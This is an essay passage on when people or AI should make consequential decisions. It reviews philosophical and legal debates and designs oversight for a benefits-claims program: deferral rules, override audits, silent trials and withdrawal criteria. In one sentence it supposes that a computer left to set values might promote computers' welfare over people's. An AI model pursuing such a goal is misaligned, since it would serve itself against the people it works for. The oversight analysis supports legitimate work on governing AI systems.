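Malone, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), recommends leaving prediction and data analysis to AI and using people to "spot nuances and apply contextual understanding". This is sensible if people do this well, but the bail judges had plenty of context and most of them used it badly.

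A person can therefore usefully override the procedure only if she has a fact it lacks, the fact predicts the outcome, and she gives it roughly the right weight. A patient's clinical history meets these conditions on average, but a defendant's address in another state doesn't. A person who is better than the procedure at the whole task will usually gain by seeing its advice, since she can tell when to ignore it. If she is worse, she should normally follow the procedure unless she can name a specific fact that it lacks and that somebody else could confirm, such as a broken leg.

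An advantage of this kind may not last. If radiologists do better with clinical histories, a developer can try to include the histories in the AI's data, though Agarwal and colleagues say that privacy rules and practical difficulties have so far made this hard. If officials' warnings predict which defendants will commit crimes, a statistician can add them to the score. When a fact turns up often enough to show that experts use it well, it is also common enough to put in a formula. People may keep their advantage with exceptions too rare to put in a formula, but because those exceptions are rare, it is hard for anyone, including the expert, to know whether the advantage is real.

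## Who may decide: authority, reasons and responsibility

Suppose a court had good evidence that a program made bail decisions as well as its best judges, and that judges who overrode it usually made worse decisions. If only accuracy mattered, the court should let the program decide. Many people would still object, and some would object however good the program became.

### Weizenbaum's objection

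The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came to this view after seeing how people reacted to DOCTOR, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning whatever a person typed into another question, without understanding any of it. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour.

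Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought a computer would always be alien to the concerns of the people it judged, because it has no body and no fear of death.

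Moor replies that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the people of a remote village better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for an infection even though it can never catch one. Moor also asks what Weizenbaum means by "bases". If he means the computer's internal workings, he hasn't shown why they must be unacceptable. If he means the reasons it gives, people can judge those for themselves, and they might be excellent.

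This answers the claim that an outsider must judge badly, but Weizenbaum objected even to an outsider who judges correctly. A man sentenced to life in prison might agree that the sentence was right and still think it should have come from someone who knows what it is to lose one's freedom. Susienka defends a similar view in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that judges and doctors have duties to each person in front of them, including duties to appreciate what a decision means for that person's life and to take responsibility for it. On her view, handing such decisions to AI fails to respect the person concerned and diminishes the people who gave up the task, even if experts would agree with every decision.

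D'Amato objects that Weizenbaum ignores cost. Most people can't afford a psychotherapist, so their choice is between a computer and nothing, and D'Amato argues that anyone who wants to forbid the computer should have to show that it does harm. He admits that it might do harm, since a patient could say he would feel better if he put botulism in the water supply, and a program that didn't recognise the word "botulism" might encourage him.

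In a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025, adults who used a therapy chatbot improved more than adults on a waiting list, which is the comparison D'Amato had in mind. The result supports D'Amato's argument, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a human therapist, because the trial didn't compare the two.

D'Amato thought the argument from cost wouldn't carry over to courts, because the parties don't pay the judge. But not having to pay the judge is of little use to people who wait years for a hearing. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

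### Moor's three maxims

Moor considers three general rules about what to keep from computers, and rejects each of them with a counterexample.

1. *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* Moor agrees that life would be worse if a computer chose which shoe you put on first. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives than doctors' decisions did, people's wish to decide for themselves would not outweigh the lives.
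2. *Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.* Some work, such as a long space flight or certain factory jobs, is so dangerous or dull that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from doing it.
3. *Computers should never make decisions that people can't override.* Moor imagines computers that drive much more safely than people, except when passengers interfere.

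To put invented numbers on the third case, suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, computers would cause 5,000, and computers that passengers could override would cause 12,000. Letting passengers override the computer would then cause 7,000 more deaths a year than leaving it in control. Waymo's driverless taxis already limit passengers' control in a somewhat similar way, since a passenger can ask the car to pull over but can't take the wheel.

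The counterexample succeeds against letting the person in the car override the computer. It doesn't show that society should give up the power to withdraw the cars, which people would need if a software update made them dangerous. Moor would presumably agree, because he says that people who delegate decisions remain responsible for asking whether the computer is competent and why it is better to use it.

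Moor himself thinks people should use computers wherever doing so best serves human values, except that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. People judge every other decision by these values, so they would have no further standard for checking a computer that changed them. Such a computer might, for example, start to promote the welfare of computers over that of people. Moor thinks this limit leaves computers a great deal to do, since people rarely change their basic values.

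### Values in ordinary decisions

Johnson objects that nobody can keep to this limit, because values are already part of how computers make decisions. Her objection is strongest against the part of Moor's rule that covers priorities. Every bail decision puts either safety or freedom ahead of the other, even if people seldom reconsider whether they value both.

Susienka gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The bank may care less about judging borrowers accurately than about avoiding bad debts. Suppose it earns 100 on each loan that is repaid and loses 900 on each default, so it breaks even at a 10% risk of default. To be safe, it refuses anyone whose risk is above 5%. Of every 1,000 people with a 7% risk whom it refuses, 930 would have repaid. The bank can't use better forecasts to determine whether it should treat these people this way.

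People chose the bank's cut-off, so the bank has not strictly broken Moor's rule. A system may also apply a value in ways nobody chose. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini image generator hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people. Susienka describes how the system then produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Google had chosen the value but not how far it should extend, which the program in effect settled.

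A more workable version of Moor's limit would require that people can find out which priorities a system applies and can change them, since the limit can't require people to keep values out of computers altogether. Even this version is hard to meet for a learned system, whose priorities may show only in the pattern of its decisions.

### D'Amato's computer judge

D'Amato proposed a thought experiment to find out what a human judge contributes. Suppose legal theorists have made the law fully determinate, so that even the hardest case has an answer in existing law. A jury or some other body still finds the facts. An operator types them into a computer, which produces a number. The plaintiff wins if the number is positive and the defendant wins if it is negative. A number near 1 means the law is almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, while a number near zero means the case is close.

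The computer would find the number by multiple regression on thousands of earlier cases, working out which facts had gone with which result. Lawyers could enter the facts they hoped to prove before going to court. If a client would lose even on her own version of the facts, her lawyer could tell her to give up. A higher court could review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

D'Amato would start with questions that come before the merits of a dispute, such as which court should hear it and which state's law applies. He thinks the public would rather have cheap, quick answers to these than perfect ones. Criminal trials would be the worst place to begin, partly because an American jury can acquit a defendant even when the law calls for conviction, and a computer that must follow the law can't.

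D'Amato thinks the main loss would be that the law stopped developing. He discusses a 1965 Wisconsin case in which a passenger sued over a car accident in Nebraska. Under a long line of precedents, the law of the place of the accident applied, and under Nebraska's law the passenger would probably have got nothing. But everyone involved lived in Wisconsin, and the court dropped the old rule and applied Wisconsin's law. A computer that had learned from the precedents would have followed them. D'Amato answers that legislatures can change the law instead, and do it more fairly because they announce the change beforehand. When a judge changes the law in the middle of a case, one side loses after relying on the old rule.

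He doubts that people would find the law dehumanised, because they would still fight over the facts in front of a jury. He is more worried that a machine that can't empathise might make some bizarre decisions. He weighs these drawbacks against lower costs, fewer lawsuits and greater impartiality, since a computer will have no bias "unless programmed to be biased". He is mistaken about bias in the computer he describes. It learns from past judgments, so it will learn the judges' prejudices too if the recorded facts indicate who the parties were.

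The thought experiment also assumes away much of what Weizenbaum cared about. If every case already has an answer, a judge who reasons well can only reach the same answer as the computer. She could still show mercy, change the law, or give people the experience of being heard, but people disagree about how much of this belongs in a court.

Courts have begun much as D'Amato suggested. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes an English online service for money claims. When a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. The American Arbitration Association has gone further with an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The program drafts an award, which a human arbitrator checks, revises if necessary and issues.

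### A human decision or a better one

Lawyers now debate whether people have a right to a human decision. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, considers the argument from explanation one of the strongest for such a right. A person who loses in court should be able to learn why, and to check that the reasons she hears are the ones that produced the decision. Cox calls such an explanation *aligned*.

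Tasioulas explains why a learned system may fail to give the reason for its decision. One program trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Another system, Lex Machina, predicts the results of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used such a system to pick the winner and a language model to write the judgment, the judgment might be legally faultless, but it wouldn't contain the reason the loser lost.

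The usual reply is that human minds are opaque too, and people sometimes hide or don't know their real reasons. On this view, people have a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. The law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Eugene Volokh would accept computer judges if expert lawyers found their written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. The reply is most convincing where human decisions are erratic. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although chance determined which judge heard each case. An applicant assigned to the first judge might reasonably have preferred a program, provided it wasn't consistently as harsh.

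### Cox's challenge to both sides

Cox thinks both arguments overlook *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when one knows all the facts. A judge may know all the facts of a case and still be unsure what justice requires.

Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that she ought to order an eviction and 40% likely that doing so would violate the tenant's basic rights. Wrongly refusing the order would cause the landlord a loss of 1, and wrongly granting it would cause the tenant a loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.6 from refusing (0.6 × 1) and 4 from granting (0.4 × 10), so she refuses. This assumes that she can compare how bad the two mistakes would be, which some philosophers deny. In her written judgment, she will probably argue that the eviction would be unlawful, although she thinks it would probably be lawful. She has behaved honourably and rationally,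 but the tenant and landlord still don't get an explanation that matches her reasons.

Cox concludes that the argument from explanation doesn't favour human judges. This seems true of how judges usually write, but a judge could set out her doubts and explain how she weighed them. If aligned explanations matter, we have a reason to ask judges for more candour.

She objects to the other side that calling a decision "better" assumes somebody knows what better is. Designers who don't know are tempted to build in the most plausible objective. Suppose a designer thinks it 60% likely that sentences should only prevent crime, and 40% likely that they should also be no harsher than the offender deserves. Two possible sentences for an offender would prevent equally many crimes, but one is much harsher than he deserves. Anyone who takes both views seriously will choose the milder sentence, because it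 is just as good on the first view and better on the second. A program built only on the first view treats the two as equal and may impose the harsher one.

This objection applies to programs with a single fixed objective. Designers can avoid that mistake by giving a program several objectives, as in the earlier nurse and cellist example. Cox also notes that engineers have begun to build systems that are uncertain about what people want. But someone must still decide how likely each view is to be right.

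Cox would ask about the scope of decisions rather than whether people or machines should make them. Society could settle its moral doubts once, with a rule for thousands of cases, or afresh in each case, or separately for each issue within a case. These methods can give conflicting answers, as the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager showed for courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

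| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each issue, the defendant loses. If they vote on the result, he wins.

Cox doesn't claim to know the right scope in general. For self-driving cars she favours rules fixed in advance, because nobody has time to deliberate during a crash. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time, which is a reason to keep people involved.

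### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas argues that with a computer judge we would lose answerability and reciprocity as well as explanation. Answerability means that a human judge commits herself to the law and to a particular verdict, and the losing side can hold her to both. Reciprocity means that citizens and officials recognise each other as people who can understand the law and choose to follow it. He compares this with Plato's contrast between a doctor who prescribes to slaves without explanation and one who talks with free patients until they understand and agree to the treatment.

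Meliniotis makes responsibility the essential requirement. He points out that the parties to an English arbitration may agree to do without written reasons, and the courts will generally still enforce the result. Explanation is therefore desirable but not essential, at least when both sides have agreed to forgo it. He argues that they still can't do without a person who adopts the decision as his own judgment and answers for it.

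Computers can't take on this role at present. Moor says that a computer may cause a decision but is not morally or legally responsible for it, and nobody can sue one. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes the resulting *responsibility gap*, the difficulty of showing that either the institution using a system or the engineers who built it are to blame for a particular decision. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI) goes further and treats a computer's decisions as different in kind, because a computer that can't feel pain or value its own life can't be a moral agent.

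The gap in responsibility is narrower in law than these arguments imply. Australians harmed by the Robodebt algorithm could sue the government. Tasioulas accepts that people remain responsible for choosing and designing a system, but he thinks this responsibility is more distant than a judge's for the case in front of her.

Even if Tasioulas is right, it is hard to say how much the closer kind of answerability is worth. Suppose a program would needlessly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants, and human judges would needlessly jail 80. Keeping the judges gives all 1,000 defendants a person who answers for the decision, but 30 more of them go to jail needlessly. Tasioulas doesn't claim that answerability must take priority, and would weigh such losses and gains separately for each area of law. He admits that real judges often fall short of his ideals, but values the fact that they *could* meet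 them. That possibility is worth less to a defendant whose hearing lasts under five minutes and whose judge asks no questions.

### What people say they want

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each participant read about one of four kinds of decision and rated how acceptable it would be for people, and for an automated system, to make it. The table gives the share who found each decision-maker at least somewhat acceptable.

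| Decision | Made by people | Made by a system |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage terms | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance premiums | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Length of prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants significantly preferred human decisions in every case except insurance. Those who favoured human decisions said people could look beyond the numbers, show compassion and recognise that someone had changed. Those who favoured a system mentioned speed, consistency and freedom from emotion. Many participants worried about bias in both people and systems.

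Surprisingly, fewer than half accepted human decisions about prison. The survey described a company making these decisions, so some participants may have been objecting to the company. Participants also weren't told that the people and the system were equally accurate. Someone who preferred a human manager may have expected her to choose better, which is a different view from Weizenbaum's. Tasioulas cites more relevant evidence from the psychologist Mandeep Dhami. The offenders she worked with wanted a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes.

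When Bosri and colleagues made participants choose between accuracy and equal treatment in the prison scenario, 80% gave priority to accuracy. However, the example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes, and people might answer differently if the bias concerned race.

### The law on automated decisions

European law gives people a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed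 to clarify that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

Whether the rules on automated decisions apply depends on what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had decided. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rules would not have covered the agency, and the lender could not have explained the score. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

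The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of these rules. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to automate significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if no person had a "meaningful" part in it, which includes decisions that someone approves without considering them.

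The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Providers must design high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and courts, so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

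In 2026, California banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone. In 2025, its governor had vetoed a bill that included a similar ban.

### Reviewers who take the blame

All of these laws rely to some extent on a person who checks the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that such a person may become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person checking the machine may take the blame for its failure and so protect the company that built it, even if he had little control over what happened.

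Suppose a benefits officer has to approve 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. A proper check takes 40 minutes, so she can do 12 a day if she does nothing else, and has to approve the other 108 unread. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and she picks files to check at random, on average she will see fewer than one of the six mistakes each day and sign the other five or so. The claimants are hardly better off than if the program had decided alone, but the agency can now say that an officer approved every case.

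A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows part of the problem. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

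Meliniotis expects something similar in arbitration. An arbitrator who lets AI summarise the evidence and draft the decision goes from being the decision's author to being its editor, and may end up as merely its publisher. The parties still see a human name on the award, although the arbitrator may know the dispute only through the AI's summary.

These arguments don't rule out human review, but they do mean that the law should hold an institution responsible for its system's mistakes unless the reviewer had the time, information and authority to prevent them. Counting how often reviewers change the result isn't enough to show that they had all three. If officers alter only three recommendations in 10,000, the program may be excellent, or the officers may have no real chance to disagree with it.

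## Designing AI decision support

Suppose a benefits office pays a weekly allowance to people who need a lot of help with daily life because of illness or disability. It handles 40,000 claims a year, and officers decide each one from a form, medical letters and a telephone interview. The office wants a program that estimates the chance that a claimant qualifies. Later it may add a language model that reads the letters and advises the officer.

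The office has checked that the program, unlike Robodebt's averages, predicts what the law requires the office to determine. The office also counts a wrongful refusal as a loss of £2,000 and a wrongful award as a loss of £500, so that it can compare mistakes with the cost of officers' time.

### Rating the facts separately

An officer who interviews a claimant forms an impression within minutes, and then tends to ask questions that confirm it. If the claimant is cheerful and articulate, the officer may underrate his trouble with stairs. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) suggests a remedy drawn from research on job interviews. The people in charge choose a handful of factors in advance. Someone rates each factor only on the evidence for it, independently of the others. Nobody discusses the case as a whole until all the ratings are in.

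The benefits office could use five factors: washing and dressing, preparing food, moving about, managing medicines, and staying safe alone. Each factor needs a rating scale with written examples. A 2 for food, for instance, might mean that the claimant can heat a meal but not cook one. Ideally, different officers rate different factors. If one officer has to rate them all, she can rate food for ten claimants before going on to medicines. The office could also keep twenty old claims with agreed ratings and compare new claims with them, as a venture capital firm in the article compares new founders with founders it already knows.

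Kahneman tried an early version in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the overall impressions from unstructured interviews. The interviewer's intuitive prediction was also useful if made after scoring the six traits, and combining it with the scores worked best. The office should therefore ask for an overall rating at the end and give it to the program as another input.

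Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise companies not to put explicit weights on the ratings, partly because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition. That advice may be sensible for a company buying a competitor, but executives' dislike of formulas is a poor reason to avoid weights in an office that handles thousands of similar claims. Such an office can easily test Dawes's equal weights on past claims.

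Dozens of studies support structured interviews in hiring. For strategic decisions, the article's only evidence is the experience of the venture capital firm, whose members said the method saved time and improved several investments. The article acknowledges that measurable effects "will take years to assess". The method will probably work for benefits interviews too, because they are more like job interviews than corporate takeovers. To check, the office could have some officers rate 200 claims the old way and others rate the same claims the new way, then compare both sets of ratings with a full investigation of each claim.

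### Dividing claims between the program and the officers

The office now has to decide which claims need an officer. Research on *learning to defer*, which began with *Predict Responsibly* (2017), provides a rule. Send a case to a person when

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < machine's expected loss.

If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time costs nothing, this becomes deferring to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right, which is the rule given in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020).

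Suppose an officer's review costs £40, and she wrongly refuses 10% of people who qualify and wrongly pays 10% of those who don't. If the program estimates a 0.6 chance that a claimant qualifies, awarding is better than refusing and has an expected loss of 0.4 × £500, or £200. The officer's expected loss from errors is 0.6 × 0.1 × £2,000 + 0.4 × 0.1 × £500, or £140. Adding the £40 for her review brings the total to £180, which is less than £200, so the claim should go to her.

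| Chance of qualifying | Program's better choice | Program's expected loss | Officer's expected loss, with her time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Refuse | £40 | £93 | Program |
| 0.10 | Refuse | £200 | £105 | Officer |
| 0.30 | Award | £350 | £135 | Officer |
| 0.60 | Award | £200 | £180 | Officer |
| 0.90 | Award | £50 | £225 | Program |

In the last row, the officer would do worse even if her time were free, because she would wrongly refuse about 9% of these claimants. In the first row, the program refuses people without an officer seeing the claim. The office may want a person to make every refusal, and the law may entitle claimants to ask for one. On these figures, sending such claims to an officer costs an extra £53 per claim.

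The program can also learn to be good at what officers do badly. If officers judge physical disabilities well but struggle with conditions that come and go, such as epilepsy, a simple program should concentrate on the second group, even if this makes it worse at the first. *Predict Responsibly* reports that a program trained to account for the decision-maker's strengths was more accurate than one that wasn't, at every rate of handing cases over. But when Feng and colleagues tried choosing between doctor and program case by case, the results were no better than replacing the weaker doctors.

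Handing a claim over completely to the officer can waste information the program has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves this with an example that fits an allowance with four equally common rates. Suppose the file narrows the right rate to two, and the interview also narrows it to two, with only one rate on both lists. A program that has only the file is right half the time, and so is an officer who has only the interview. No rule for choosing between them can do better than half, but a program that also receives the officer's interview notes is always right.

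Sometimes a claim is worth sending to the officer only if she is given more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the rule to paid advice, and shows that advice is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its price. Suppose a less reliable officer makes mistakes 15% of the time. Sending her the claim with a 0.6 chance costs £250 in all, so the program should keep it. If a £30 report from the claimant's doctor would cut her error rate to 8%, the total falls to £182 and the claim should go to her.

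An officer whose errors are predictable can also be useful. Suppose officers estimate how many hours of help a claimant needs each week, and one officer's estimates are always about six hours too low. If her estimates otherwise vary by only two hours either way, her average squared error is 6² + 2², or 40. Adding six hours to every estimate reduces it to 4. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns such corrections while also learning whose answers are worth paying for. On four sets of test data, it cost less than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. However, the method assumes that asking for an answer doesn't change it, and an officer who discovers that the program adds six hours may start adjusting her estimates to compensate.

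### When the officer's error rate is uncertain

The office has to estimate the officer's 10% error rate. If it fully investigated 50 of her decisions and found five mistakes, her true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. For the claim with a 0.6 chance, her total cost would be between £82 and £348, compared with £200 for the program. The break-even error rate is 11.4%, so a sample of 50 is too small to show whether she or the program should take that claim. The claim with a 0.3 chance should still go to her, because even at a 22% error rate her total cost would be £249, compared with £350 for the program.

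Checking 400 decisions, about as many as the typical doctor had made in the Chinese pregnancy data, would narrow the range for her error rate only to between 7% and 13%, which still includes the break-even rate. The office need not worry much about this, because even if her true rate is 13%, sending her the claim costs only £22 more than leaving it with the program. Investigators should spend their time on uncertainties that could lead to expensive mistakes. They should also measure her error rate on the kind of claim the program would send her, because claims that are hard for the program may be hard for her too.

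Another difficulty is estimating the program's own error rate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that gets feedback on a machine's answer only when an expert reviews it. If the machine does well on its first few reviewed cases of some kind, the system may stop sending such cases to experts, and then no further reviews can show that the early results were lucky. A machine that gets ten out of ten right could still have a true accuracy of only 75%. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume a low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise.

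The calculation also includes the cost of waiting. Suppose each hour's delay costs a claimant 50p and the officers finish one claim an hour. Sending a claim to an officer when 100 others are already in the queue then costs about £50 more, which is enough to move the claim with a 0.6 chance back to the program. This is efficient, but two people with identical claims may get different treatment because one applied in a busy week. An office that finds this unfair should hire more officers or accept the longer queue.

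Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that experts are always right, so their results provide little evidence about how it would work with officers who make mistakes. As a simpler precaution, the benefits office can randomly pick 2% of the claims that the program would settle and have an officer decide them without seeing the program's answer.

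### Auditing overrides

The office shows officers the program's recommendation to award or refuse each claim that goes to them. To find out whether officers improve on the program, the office needs to examine only the overrides, because when an officer agrees with the program, the result is the same as it would be from the program alone. When an officer overrides the program on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. If wrongly awarding a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, overriding helps only if officers are right in more than half of their overrides.

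The number of overrides needed depends on how small a difference the office wants to detect. To distinguish 55% from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, it needs

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²,

or about 780 overrides. If officers override 5% of recommendations, it takes about 15,700 recommendations to produce that many. A small office that makes 4,000 recommendations a year would wait almost four years. But large differences show up quickly. If officers are right 70% of the time, about 47 overrides will usually be enough, so a small office can still find out whether its officers are very good or very bad at this.

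When one kind of mistake costs more than the other, how often an officer must be right for her overrides to help depends on their direction. Changing a refusal to an award saves £2,000 if she is right and costs £500 if she is wrong, so it helps if she is right more than 20% of the time. Changing an award to a refusal saves £500 if she is right and costs £2,000 if she is wrong, so it helps only if she is right more than 80% of the time.

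| Override | Officer right | Saved by correct overrides | Lost by mistaken overrides | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal changed to award | 160 (40%) | £320,000 | £120,000 | £200,000 saved |
| Award changed to refusal | 280 (70%) | £140,000 | £240,000 | £100,000 lost |

Officers are right in 55% of all these overrides, and more often when they refuse someone the program would pay than when they make an award it would refuse. Even so, the office should require a second opinion before those refusals and leave officers free to make the awards.

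Someone also has to establish whether the program or the officer was right. A parole board can't do so when an override keeps a man in prison, because nobody sees what he would have done if released. A benefits office can fully investigate any claim, whatever the decision. It shouldn't rely on appeals, because people who wrongly receive money rarely appeal. The investigator shouldn't know what either the program or the officer decided. If investigators are right only 90% of the time, an officer who is right in 55% of overrides will appear to be right in 54%, and the audit will need about 1,220 overrides instead of 780.

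The office should tell officers how their own overrides turned out, because Berger and colleagues found tentative signs that such feedback helps people use advice.

### Introducing the program, and taking it out again

Before any officer sees a recommendation, the office should run the program silently on new claims for some months. Officers decide as usual, and investigators check a random sample of claims against both decisions. *The silent trial*, by Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022), describes a silent test of a program that predicted from ultrasound scans which infants had an obstructed kidney. The program's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the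 AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

A silent run doesn't show how officers will react to the program. For that, the office can introduce it by lottery, as the Wisconsin court did with its risk score. If chance decides claim by claim, an officer may learn from the recommendations she sees and apply the lesson to claims without one, which hides part of the effect. Drawing lots among teams avoids this but provides less information, because claims within a team tend to resemble one another. Suppose 20 teams handle 500 claims each. If a correlation of 0.02 links the results within a team, the 10,000 claims are worth only

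10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.02),

or about 910 independent ones. A sensible compromise is to introduce the program to all the teams over a year, in random order, so that each team provides results with and without it. Investigators can also score what the program would have done alone, a comparison missing from the Nairobi and Swedish trials.

After that, the office has to watch for *drift*, a change in the claims, the law or the program that makes old test results unreliable. Suppose tests showed an error rate of 8%. If investigators check 200 random claims a month, they should find about 16 mistakes, and fewer than 28 in nearly every month. An alarm at 28 would probably go off in the first month if the error rate doubled, but would take about two years on average if the rate rose only to 10%. The office should therefore also count the mistakes over the last twelve months. It would expect 192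 among 2,400 claims, and an alarm at 232 would probably go off within a year if the rate rose to 10%. The office should run both checks on wrongful refusals alone, and on groups of claimants whom a change might affect first, such as people with a newly recognised illness. A new version of a language model counts as a new program and needs its own silent run.

The office should write down in advance what will make it withdraw the program. For example, if the yearly total passes 232, officers take over all decisions until someone finds the cause. The power to order this should belong to someone whose career doesn't depend on the program. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging, but it continued because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The office also needs enough officers who can decide claims without the program. If it has dismissed half of them, it can't withdraw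 the program, and those who remain may decide badly if they are out of practice. The office could test this by switching the program off for a week every year.

### Advice from a language model

A language model can read a ten-page medical letter and recommend an award in fluent prose. If an officer reads the recommendation first, it may influence how she interprets the letter. The obvious precaution is to have her record her five ratings and a provisional decision before she sees the advice.

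In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if clinicians see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. In their trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. The clinicians used a strong model on test cases, so seeing the AI's opinion first might do more harm when a decision-maker has a weaker model.

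A better reason for the officer to go first is that the office then has a record of what she thought before she saw the advice. It can count how often the advice changed a right decision into a wrong one, and how often it changed a wrong one into a right one. If she sees the advice first, her agreement with it could mean that she was persuaded, that she already thought the same, or that she was in a hurry.

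The office should also ask the model for options. Bellenguez and colleagues describe decision systems as having a *moderator*, which keeps the process moving, a *generator*, which produces possible solutions, and a *decider*, which picks one. A model can generate options without making the decision. If someone asks it only whether to award or refuse, its answer may leave out the option of paying the allowance for six months and reviewing the case after the claimant's operation. It is better to ask for at least three lawful courses of action, the facts for and against each, and a fact that would change the answer. The officer should write down her own ideas before reading the list.

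Lists like this may have the drawback of making people's work more alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought these stories more creative than those written without help, but they were also more like one another. The experiment didn't test official decisions. An office could do so by giving a random half of its officers the list and the other half a single recommendation, then having investigators judge the results.

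Summaries can also leave out conditions that matter to a decision. Suppose a doctor writes that a claimant can't dress himself "at present, though surgery in March may help". The model's summary includes only that he can't dress himself, and the manager who signs a ten-year award sees only the summary. Hill calls this *qualification attrition*, the gradual loss of doubts and conditions as a case moves from one step to the next, and argues that it can spoil a decision even if everyone involved works competently. His argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but the office can easily test for the problem. It could put known caveats into 100 practice files, send the files through the whole process, and count how many of the caveats reach the person who signs.

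### One model in many offices

If fifty offices rely on their own officers, the officers' mistakes tend to differ. One officer is harsh about back pain and another about depression, so a claimant with back pain who meets the first may do better on appeal. If all fifty offices use the same language model, and it misreads "I manage with my daughter's help" as a sign that the claimant manages alone, everyone who writes that sentence risks being wrongly assessed, whichever office handles the claim.

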